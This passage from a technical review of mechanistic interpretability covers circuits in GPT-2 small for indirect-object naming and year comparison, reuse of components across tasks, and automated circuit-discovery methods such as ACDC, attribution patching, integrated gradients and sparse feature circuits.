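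All of these tests also leave the MLPs running. Ablating only the first MLP reverses the sign of the logit difference. Ablating any other single MLP has little effect, but ablating all of them except the first lowers the logit difference to −1.1. The MLPs are therefore essential, but the account does not explain what they do. It also does not explain the layer norms, which rescale the residual stream before components use it, or why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

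If the model finds the recipient by rejecting repeated names, repeating the recipient's name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences about the recipient, such as "Mary had a good day", before the final clause. The share of cases in which the model favored the subject over the recipient rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With the same kind of sentence about John, the subject, the share was only 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the increase. They concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

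### What causes self-repair

Later papers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues guessed that it comes from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained part of it differently after studying head 10.7 on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already occurred, the head attends to that occurrence and lowers the word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", it suppresses a second "love", which makes "war" more likely. Ablating everything in the head except this behaviour preserved 76.9% of the head's effect.

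Copy suppression automatically produces some self-repair. Normally, the name movers promote "Mary" and head 10.7 partly suppresses it. When the name movers are removed, head 10.7 has less to suppress, so the score for "Mary" falls less than expected. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on IOI to the two negative heads. The backup heads work differently. The name movers' output normally turns the backup heads' attention away from the name, and removing that output lets them attend to the name and copy it. Copy suppression also appears, more weakly, in models trained without dropout, so dropout is unlikely to be the only cause of self-repair.

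Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also observed self-repair outside this task, in several model families on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied widely from one token to the next and sometimes more than made up for the ablated head's contribution. Perhaps 30% of it came from layer norm. Layer norm divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, and ablating a head tends to shrink the stream, so the division amplifies whatever is left.

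*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) finds backups by measuring each head's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers removed, and ranking heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking separated the eight known backups from the other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.665. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, as one would expect of parts that compensate for each other. Adding the top-ranked heads to a circuit without backups reduced its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24.

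Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant until something activates them. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They varied the signal from name movers 9.6 and 9.9 gradually, on a scale $\lambda$ that runs from 1 (normal) through 0 (no preference for either name) to −1 (reversed), and measured the contribution $E$ of each later head to the answer. On their account, it follows a straight line,

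$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the name movers. A negative slope $\gamma$ means that the head already opposes the name movers in the intact model, and ablation merely releases this opposition.

Seven of the ten later heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test fitted the line, all with negative slopes. The evidence is much stronger for suppression than for the backup heads. Head 10.7 had a slope of −0.886, the next steepest was −0.127, and two of the backup heads had slopes indistinguishable from zero. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out heads that become active only after an ablation.

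### Changed sentences and the model's mistakes

Repeating the recipient's name should defeat the circuit completely, because the procedure would then discard both names. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this and found that the circuit did better than the full model:

| Mentions of the recipient | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference |
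|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 |

This happens because the test mean-ablates everything outside the circuit, leaving only the path from the second "John" into the duplicate-token and induction heads. These heads can therefore detect only the repetition of "John", even if "Mary" occurs three times. In effect, the test determines which name the circuit rejects. The problem doesn't show up in the original sentences because "John" is the only name repeated in them.

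Nainani and colleagues also searched for new circuits on the changed sentences. These contained all the original heads, with edge overlaps of 92% and 85%. Most of the difference came from extra connections to the added words. The list of heads therefore generalized better to the changed sentences than the simple three-step procedure did.

The circuit also reproduces the model's mistakes poorly. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found that the model made 884 errors on 100,000 IOI sentences. With the other heads mean-ablated, the published circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Because errors are rare, a rule that always names the recipient would agree with the model about 99% of the time without reproducing any of its mistakes.

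To recover the errors, Zhang and colleagues extended the circuit with 63 additional nodes, each a head at a particular position. On new sentences, this raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Many of the recovered errors depended on the object being given, which the original templates treat as interchangeable. The added heads carry information about the object to the S-inhibition heads, whose altered output then causes the name movers to attend to the wrong name. Replacing this information with the information for "snack" restored the right answer in 107 of 137 recovered errors.

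The object also plays a large part in an apparent conflict over how good GPT-2 small is at the task. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, report an accuracy of 79.7% on 300 prompts and treat this as consistent with the 99.3% reported by Wang and colleagues. The 99.3% is how often the model gives the recipient's name a higher logit than the other name, while the 79.7% is how often the first word it generates is exactly the recipient's name. If Mary is the recipient and the model gives "the" a probability of 40%, "Mary" 35% and "John" 2%, it succeeds on the first measure and fails on the second.

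Most of the failures came from prompts in which the object was "the keys". The model failed 93.3% of these, compared with 7.5% of the rest. Moghadasi and Ghaderi at first suspected a learned feature that responds to cryptographic keys, since it was far more active on failed prompts. But ablating it lowered accuracy on the "keys" prompts from 6.7% to 4.4%. A simpler possibility is that people often give the keys "to the" owner or driver, so the model continues with "the" instead of a name. That would lower the 79.7% accuracy without affecting the comparison between "Mary" and "John".

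### The same task in other models

In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that a small set of heads again acted directly on the logits, but not all of them attended to the two names. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in random seed. In each model, they tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads. They replaced the heads' outputs at the last token with those from a sentence with a different answer, and looked for the smallest subset that reliably switched the model to that answer. Three S-inhibition heads were enough in GPT-2 small. The other models were similarly accurate, but the size of the smallest subset varied.

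The findings of three heads and of 26 heads are compatible, because this experiment leaves the rest of the model working and tests only where an intervention can redirect the answer. But it shows that a list of heads from one training run may not transfer to another.

The heads' output may be more consistent. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) searched the residual stream for a limited set of directions that carries the answer. In all six models tested, which included three sizes of GPT-2, LLaMA-3.1 and Gemma-2, it found a set that could be used to reverse the answer. In five of the models, removing these directions at only the second mention of the subject or only the last token left performance well above chance, while removing them at both brought it close to chance. Most of the heads in the GPT-2 small circuit also write their output at these two positions,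 so different models may process the task along a broadly similar route even if they use different heads.

Researchers now also use the circuit as a reference for judging automated explanations. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an AI agent the heads from six published circuit analyses, including IOI in GPT-2 small and in Pythia-160M, and compared its explanations with the human ones. The human explanations were sometimes questionable. For example, earlier work had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but on ordinary text it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. Agreement with the published labels was also hard to interpret, because Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, showed signs of having memorised the published findings for at least one task.

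## The circuit that compares years, and parts shared between tasks

The circuit that names the recipient consists of attention heads, and its discoverers did not explain what the MLPs do. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) traces how GPT-2 small performs another task, which depends mainly on MLPs. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the next token should be a number above 32.

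They generated 10,000 such sentences from 120 nouns and many different years. GPT-2 splits 1732 into the tokens "17" and "32" but has a single token for common years such as 1700, so they left those out. Write $YY$ for the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ for the probability of the two-digit number $y$. Their two measures are:

$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y > YY} p_y - \sum_{y \le YY} p_y, \qquad \text{cutoff sharpness} = p_{YY+1} - p_{YY-1}.$$

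GPT-2's probability difference was 81.7%. If it gave probability only to two-digit numbers, that would mean about 91% on valid years and 9% on invalid ones. Cutoff sharpness serves as a second measure because a model that always answered "99" would get a perfect score on probability difference. That model's cutoff sharpness would normally be zero, while GPT-2's was 6.0%. GPT-2 also favours plausible durations, and its probabilities fall off 15 to 20 years after the start year.

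### From the start year to the comparison

Hanna and colleagues used path patching, taking the replacement activations from the same sentence with the start year changed from 1732 to 1701. A component that normally makes years above 32 more likely then does so for all years above 01, including 02 to 32, which are wrong.

Patching each component's direct path to the logits identified MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1. An MLP works on one token position at a time, so another component has to bring the start year to the end of the sentence. Hanna and colleagues therefore patched the paths that run through each MLP. For MLP 10, these included both the direct path to the logits and the path through MLP 11. They found that MLP 9 relies on head 9.1, and MLP 8 on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11.

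At the last position, these heads attend to the "32" in "1732" and write a vector that points towards the token "32". Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are also induction heads in the recipient-naming circuit. An induction head would attend to "32" here, because the sentence ends in "17" and "32" follows an earlier "17".

The MLPs turn this copy of the start year into a preference for later years. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of all the years above it, and MLP 11 raises roughly the next 50. MLP 8 shows no such pattern and mostly supplies the later MLPs. Patching each MLP's direct and indirect paths separately lowered performance by these amounts:

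| MLP | Direct path to the logits | Paths through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

Hanna and colleagues then examined the 3,072 neurons of MLP 10, most of which they could patch with almost no effect. No single neuron can do the comparison. Each one has a fixed effect $w_n(y)$ on the logit of each year $y$, and its activation $a_n(YY)$ only scales that pattern up or down. The correct pattern changes shape with the start year, so it has to come from a sum:

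$$\text{effect on year } y = \sum_n a_n(YY)\, w_n(y).$$

Suppose neuron A is active for start years above 30 and lowers the scores of all years up to 30, while neuron B is active for start years above 60 and lowers the scores of years from 31 to 60. A start year of 45 activates only A, which rules out the years up to 30. A start year of 70 activates both and rules out everything up to 60. More neurons would make the steps finer. In GPT-2, the ten most important neurons of MLP 10 together roughly performed the comparison, and the top 100 or 200 produced a consistent step just after the start year.

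This explains how the neurons' outputs combine, but not how each neuron comes to be active for the right start years. A two-dimensional projection of the MLPs' inputs arranged them in order of start year, but removing those two dimensions barely changed performance. Erasing all the information about the start year that a linear method could extract from the heads' output only reduced the probability difference to 64.7%. In the modular addition network, by contrast, removing the directions that held the circular structure destroyed performance.

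### Tests and misfires

To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave the real start year only to the paths in the circuit and 1701 to everything else. The probability difference was 72.7%, or 89% of the full model's. Cutoff sharpness rose to 8%, so the circuit doesn't match the model exactly. In this test, the seven heads still received normal input from all earlier layers. A longer version of the circuit, which traces the start year back through MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in the first layer, had a probability difference of 71.5%.

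In the reverse experiment, the circuit received 1701 and the rest of the model received the real year. The probability difference fell to −36.6%. A negative score would be expected if the model were now favoring years soon after 1701, many of which come before the real start year. The circuit therefore largely controls which year the model compares with.

The same circuit also handles some other prompts. It preserved 98.8% of the model's performance on sentences of the form "... started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17", and 88.9% on price ranges such as "$1732 to $17". On a rising list of years it preserved only 67.8%, but adding MLP 7 and two more heads raised this to 90.3%.

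The circuit also operates where it should not. When a sentence gives the end year and leaves the start year to be completed, GPT-2 uses the same circuit and still predicts a later year. It makes the same mistake with BC dates, where the numbers should go down. But after "1732 is smaller than 17", where the circuit would give a correct answer, GPT-2 uses different components and repeats "32".

So GPT-2 does not have a general procedure for comparing numbers that it applies whenever the meaning requires a comparison. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and generalisation. It works with several kinds of sentence, so it does more than recall particular examples, but the MLPs could still be a lookup table. The task has only 97 start years, and a table that stored the later years for each would give the same answers as a real comparison. The misfires don't show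 which of the two the MLPs use, because they concern when the circuit operates and not how the MLPs produce their output.

### Circuits with parts in common

If every task used a separate circuit, a full collection of circuits might be no easier to understand than the model itself, so researchers have looked for parts that recur across tasks.

One comparison comes from a small model with four layers of attention heads and no MLPs. The task is to complete a docstring, the note in a Python function that describes its arguments. If the function takes the arguments "load", "size", "files" and "last", and the docstring has described "load" and "size", the next name should be "files". The circuit has three parts:

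1. In the function's definition, heads 1.4 and 2.0 pass information about "size" forward to the position of "files".
2. In the docstring, head 1.4 acts as an induction head. It finds "size", the last argument described, and copies information about it to the end of the prompt.
3. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 use the match to attend to "files" in the definition, and copy it.

The last two heads resemble the name movers in GPT-2 small, but this is a different model, so the two circuits can share roles but not heads. On a harder version of the task with extra argument names, eight heads alone chose the right name 42% of the time, compared with 56% for the full model and 17% by chance. Adding three heads raised the circuit's accuracy to 58%.

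Head 1.4 has two functions within a single circuit. It attends to preceding tokens in the definition and works as an induction head in the docstring. Counting the heads that two tasks share can therefore mislead, since both tasks could need this head but use it for different things.

O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, used the docstring, greater-than and recipient-naming circuits as reference answers to test an automatic search method. This test is convenient, but it penalizes a method for finding any component the original researchers missed.

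Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found a version of the recipient-naming circuit in GPT-2 medium and compared it with the same model's circuit for a task about coloured objects. A typical prompt in the colour task describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. Both circuits detect a repeated word and use mover heads to copy the answer. They differ mainly in how other heads direct the mover heads. In recipient naming, inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name, while in the colour task three other heads direct them towards the object in the question.

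GPT-2 medium always named one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues found that the inhibition heads were active but did not favour the wrong colours. When they forced three inhibition heads and a negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This intervention required knowing which colours were wrong, so the accuracy gain is weaker evidence than the response of the mover heads. Their attention to the wrong colours fell, as the recipient-naming circuit would predict, so the connection between inhibition heads and mover heads seems to work in both tasks.

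Merullo and colleagues also checked that unrelated circuits overlap less. The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 medium had 18 components, of which four were also in the colour circuit and three in the recipient-naming circuit. The overlap between the colour and recipient-naming tasks was not consistent in larger models. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task, the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL. Half of the top recipient-naming heads in GPT-2 XL still played the same role in the colour task, but they were not among the most important heads for that task.

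Sequence continuation is closer to the greater-than task. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) studied how GPT-2 small continues sequences of numerals, number words and months. Removing any one of heads 0.1, 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1 from the circuit lowered the score by more than 20% on all three tasks, and removing MLP 9 lowered it by more than 90%. Head 4.4 detects neighbouring members of a sequence, head 7.11 passes the information to the last position, and head 9.1 and MLP 9 promote the next member. Head 9.1 and MLP 9 are also in the greater-than circuit, where promoting the next number would help too.

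Lan and colleagues found heads with similar roles in Llama-2-7B. Ablating the heads that the model uses to continue sequences made it fail on 92% to 100% of two-digit additions and subtractions, compared with 20% to 33% when random heads were ablated. They suggest that these tasks share circuits. But the result could also mean that some heads are needed for almost every task, and ablating random heads is a weak control for this possibility.

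### Shared parts and shared algorithms

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used the circuits of other tasks as a better control. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, recipient naming and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. When the nodes were attention heads and whole MLPs, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With single neurons as nodes, the difference was 29.4 points. But the neurons varied from prompt to prompt, and neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's prompts typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one prompt.

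In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were whole MLPs. Sharing an entire MLP is therefore poor evidence of a shared algorithm, which weakens the case based on MLP 9. This objection applies less to Merullo and colleagues, who compared mostly heads, found little overlap with greater-than, and tested how the shared heads interact.

The overlap between circuits also depends on the search method. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. The circuits that two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that one of those methods found for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

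The results differ again when circuits are compared by their edges. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) reports an average edge overlap of 0.27 among recipient naming, coloured objects and a task that requires tracking objects. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) also compares edges, in five models of up to 8 billion parameters. It found that the circuits for calculating with digits and with number words were relatively similar, but those for calculating an expression and for spelling it out were not.

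Kisako and colleagues also tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task. Arithmetic and grammar circuits mostly could not perform each other's tasks. This test can give a different result from counting shared edges, because a few edges may account for much of a circuit's performance, and two circuits with little overlap may still share those edges.

Other work finds that models reuse parts when only the form of a task changes. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that, on average, 73% of the heads that represent a task were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction or examples. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes a small core of neurons shared across arithmetic in symbols, code and word problems, with less overlap among lower-ranked neurons.

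This kind of overlap can help predict mistakes. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters the same sums in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, but 36.4% with English words, 17.9% with Spanish and 6.8% with Italian. The overlap between the neurons used for digits and for words fell in the same order, from 0.145 in English to 0.078 in Spanish and 0.069 in Italian. Models with more overlap were also more accurate on sums in English words, with a correlation of 0.75.

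The same held for individual problems. The model almost always failed a problem written in words if it barely engaged the neurons used for digits, and engaging them made a correct answer more likely but far from certain. The model's uncertainty about its next token predicted success as well as this overlap did in English, and better in the other two languages. De Varda and colleagues do not know what the shared neurons compute, so their results link overlap to success without identifying a common algorithm.

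## From patching by hand to graphs of sparse features

Researchers found the recipient-naming and greater-than circuits by hand, choosing each patching experiment based on the results of the last. This is slow, and comparing many tasks and models requires many circuits. Later work has therefore automated the search, and has also replaced heads and whole MLPs with smaller nodes that are easier to interpret.

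### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. The researcher still chooses the task, the prompts and the kind of node. ACDC then does the following:

1. Take the whole graph as the candidate circuit and order its nodes from the output back to the input.
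2. At each node, take the incoming edges one by one and replace what each edge carries with its value on a corrupted prompt.
3. If the candidate's predictions barely change, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Continue until every edge has had its turn.

Conmy and colleagues measure the change with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Let $G$ be the full model, $H$ the current candidate and $H_{\text{new}}$ the candidate without the edge. ACDC removes the edge if

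$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher sets. A lower threshold keeps more edges.

Each test requires another run of the model, and GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. One search on the recipient-naming task took eight minutes on a single A100 GPU, but searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. Search time rises quickly with model size, because each run takes longer and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components.

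ACDC recovered parts of the known circuits and included few incorrect components. On the greater-than task it kept 68 edges, all from the published circuit, or about a quarter of the 262 that Conmy and colleagues count there. On recipient naming it kept nine heads, all from the published 26, but missed the two negative name movers. At a much lower threshold it kept 443 edges and found both negative heads, along with several heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed. When the search used the logit difference instead of the KL divergence, it did not find the negative heads at any threshold, because removing them improves the logit difference.

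In the docstring model, ACDC found head 1.0, which the original researchers later added to their circuit. It also found head 1.4 but could not show that this head has two functions, because the graph did not separate token positions.

Redundancy can also make ACDC miss part of a mechanism. In the toy model with two identical sub-circuits joined by an OR operation, ACDC removes the first one it reaches and then has to keep the second, so the search order determines which one is missing.

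The choice of ablation matters too. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. With zero ablation, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly. With corrupted activations, its score for telling correct edges from incorrect ones was 0.68 on one program and 0.20 on the other, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. On the docstring task, however, zero ablation gave far worse results than corrupted activations. Neither ablation worked well on every task, and a researcher studying a new task has no known circuit to check which one to trust.

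### Estimating the effect of a patch

Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate. Suppose an edge carries the value $z$ on the clean prompt and $z'$ on the corrupted one, and let $L$ be the score. The estimated effect of the patch is

$$(z' - z)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z},$$

the change in the activation times the rate at which the score responds to it on the clean prompt. If $z$ is a vector, the product is a dot product. Models compute such derivatives during training with a backward pass, which yields the derivative for every internal value at once. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass therefore give an estimate for every edge, however many there are.

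Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, kept the edges with the largest estimates, ignoring sign. On two of three tasks, these edges matched the published circuits better than ACDC's did. But the estimates were poor. In the docstring model, they explained only 27% of the variance in the effects of real patches and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. Running ACDC on the edges left after attribution patching improved the results further, which suggests using attribution patching to discard most edges and real patching to check the rest.

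The estimate fails completely where the score is flat. Suppose the score is the output of a ReLU, which is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Let $z$ be −1 on the clean prompt and 3 on the corrupted one. A real patch raises the score from 0 to 3. But at −1 a small change in $z$ has no effect, so the derivative is 0 and the estimate is $4 \times 0 = 0$, which would lead the search to discard an edge that matters.

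Integrated gradients repairs this by averaging the derivative over several points between the two values:

$$(z' - z)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\right|_{\,z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')}.$$

With $m = 5$ steps, the example gives:

| Point | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average derivative is 0.6, so the estimate is $4 \times 0.6 = 2.4$, much closer to the true effect of 3. A hundred steps would give 2.96.

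Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) applied this idea to edges in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. They blended the token vectors of the two prompts in five different proportions, ran the model on each blend and averaged the derivatives. With this method, they could also use the KL divergence as the score. Plain attribution patching cannot use it because the divergence is at its minimum of zero on the clean prompt, so every derivative there is also zero.

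They compared the two methods with real patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. The differences were largest on choosing a verb that agrees with its subject and on naming a category, such as "gems" for diamonds. On verb agreement, the circuits from plain attribution patching were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. At 100 and 200 edges, they contained no connected route from the input to the output. One reason was that the method scored the essential edge from the token vectors to the first MLP too low. On recipient naming, when the score was the logit difference, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while real patching quickly exceeded 0.8.

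Integrated gradients ranked the few dozen most important edges better, and these edges largely determine whether a small circuit works. Surprisingly, it did not consistently estimate the effect of a patch more accurately.

The experiments also show that overlap with a published circuit is a weak test of faithfulness. Circuits from plain attribution patching shared most of their nodes with manually found circuits but were often unfaithful. Overlap between tasks can also mislead. The circuits for naming a category and for naming a capital's country had a node overlap of 0.58, but the category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task and the capitals circuit only 0.2 on the category task. The category circuit is much larger, which probably explains the asymmetry.

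Researchers are still trying to improve the estimates. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for the curvature of the score, and relevance propagation changes the rules of the backward pass.

### A common benchmark

Mueller and colleagues introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in *MIB* (2025) to compare such methods on the same tasks. Its circuit track covers recipient naming, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and the benchmark uses only model-task pairs where the model is at least 75% accurate.

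Each method produces circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges. The benchmark measures each circuit's faithfulness, rescaled so that the full model scores 1, and plots it against size. Two scores summarise the curve. The performance ratio is the area under it, and the circuit-model distance is the area between it and 1. A circuit that favours the right answer more strongly than the model does therefore improves the first score but worsens the second. The distance is the better score when the goal is to explain what the model does, including its mistakes.

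In the original comparison, attribution methods and methods that learn which edges to keep did best. A shared competition in 2025 then tested eight new methods from three teams. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report these results for recipient naming on private test data:

| Method | Distance, GPT-2 small | Distance, Qwen-2.5 | Ratio, GPT-2 small | Ratio, Qwen-2.5 |
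|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Stable-edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |

Stable-edge selection, an entry by Nikankin and colleagues, recalculates the scores on resampled training prompts and drops edges that help on some samples and hurt on others. It also keeps a fixed share of edges with positive effects and chooses the whole set by optimisation. The hybrid ensemble, from *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025), averages the scores of several attribution methods with those of edge pruning, a slower method that learns which edges to keep. Here, edge pruning starts from the attribution scores.

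The ensemble's ratio of 2.43 in GPT-2 small means that its circuits typically favoured the right name far more strongly than the model does. A high ratio may just mean that the method left out components that work against the answer, such as the negative name movers. No single set of circuits could have both a ratio of 2.43 and a distance of 0.03, so the two columns must describe different choices of edges.

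The ranking also changes on harder tasks. For Llama-3.1 on the more difficult science questions, attribution patching had a distance of 0.18, while two versions of integrated gradients had 0.22 and 0.37. The benchmark also includes models built to contain a known circuit. On these models, integrated gradients over the inputs scored 0.71, plain attribution patching 0.73 and integrated gradients over the activations 0.81, where 1 is perfect. A method can lead on faithfulness without being best at finding the right edges. These are the competition results of November 2025, and the leaderboard is still open to new entries.

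These methods all repeat the search for each new task. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes a neural network that learns from labelled circuits and predicts the circuit for an unseen combination of model and task. In preliminary results, it was competitive with methods that search each case from scratch. Even when the search is automated, explaining what the components do still largely requires human analysis, as *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes.

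### Sparse features as nodes

The explanation is easier if the nodes are easy to interpret. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of heads and MLPs. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream in every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Each SAE splits an activation $x$ into

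$$x = \sum_i f_i\, v_i + b + \varepsilon,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how active the feature is, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

The sum is exact because it includes the error, so Marks and colleagues could treat features and errors as parts of the model itself, each a node at a particular token position. They estimated each node's effect with integrated gradients, estimated the edges in a similar way, and kept those above a threshold. The errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. Leaving them out would have hidden how much of the behaviour the features failed to explain.

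The main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", the verb has to agree with "athlete", not "managers". Across four sentence structures, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. The comparison favors the features, though, because one error node can hold an entire vector of unexplained activity. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely damaged performance. The test also left the first two layers intact, since their features mostly respond to particular words and would not carry over to new sentences.

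To get a circuit small enough to label by hand, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold for sentences like the one about the athlete. The resulting circuit has 86 nodes and seems to reach the right verb by two routes. In one, features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs directly. In the other, features that detect the clause boundary help move this information to the end of the clause. The circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so it doesn't account for most of the model's behaviour on these sentences.

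A second experiment tested whether the features were useful for changing a model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to distinguish the biographies of professors from those of nurses. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. They then found the 67 features in its circuit, looked at the texts that activated each one, and judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession. One kind, for example, promoted words associated with women. They ablated these features and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

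| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50% in the middle column. Removing the features brought the score close to this, and after retraining on the same biased data, the classifier performed almost as well as one trained on balanced data. Removing neurons worked less well, even though Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to choose them. They needed that data because almost none of the neurons in the circuit were interpretable enough to judge.

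This is stronger evidence than a faithfulness score, because the features predicted how the classifier would behave on people unlike those in its training data. But gender is an easy cue to recognise, and the model is very small. *MIB* found that SAE features were no better than the ordinary dimensions of a model's activations for locating a concept chosen in advance. Features helped in the biography experiment because a person could interpret them without already knowing what to look for.

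### Replacing the MLP with a transcoder

SAEs make activations easier to read, but they don't simplify the computation between one layer's activations and the next. Suppose one feature before an MLP responds to Polish surnames, another after it responds to surnames in general, and a researcher wants to know how the first affects the second. A typical SAE feature is spread over many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. The first feature may therefore strongly affect the second on one prompt, where the relevant neurons are active, and have no effect on it on another, where they are inactive.

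Patching or a gradient measures the effect only on a given prompt, so it does not show whether English surnames would also activate the second feature, or whether another word in the sentence could stop Polish surnames from activating it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) makes this point. Averaging over many prompts does not solve the problem, because it hides the effect on each one.

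Their solution is to replace the MLP. A transcoder takes the same input $x$ as the MLP and learns to produce the same output, but through a much larger set of features of which only a few are active:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

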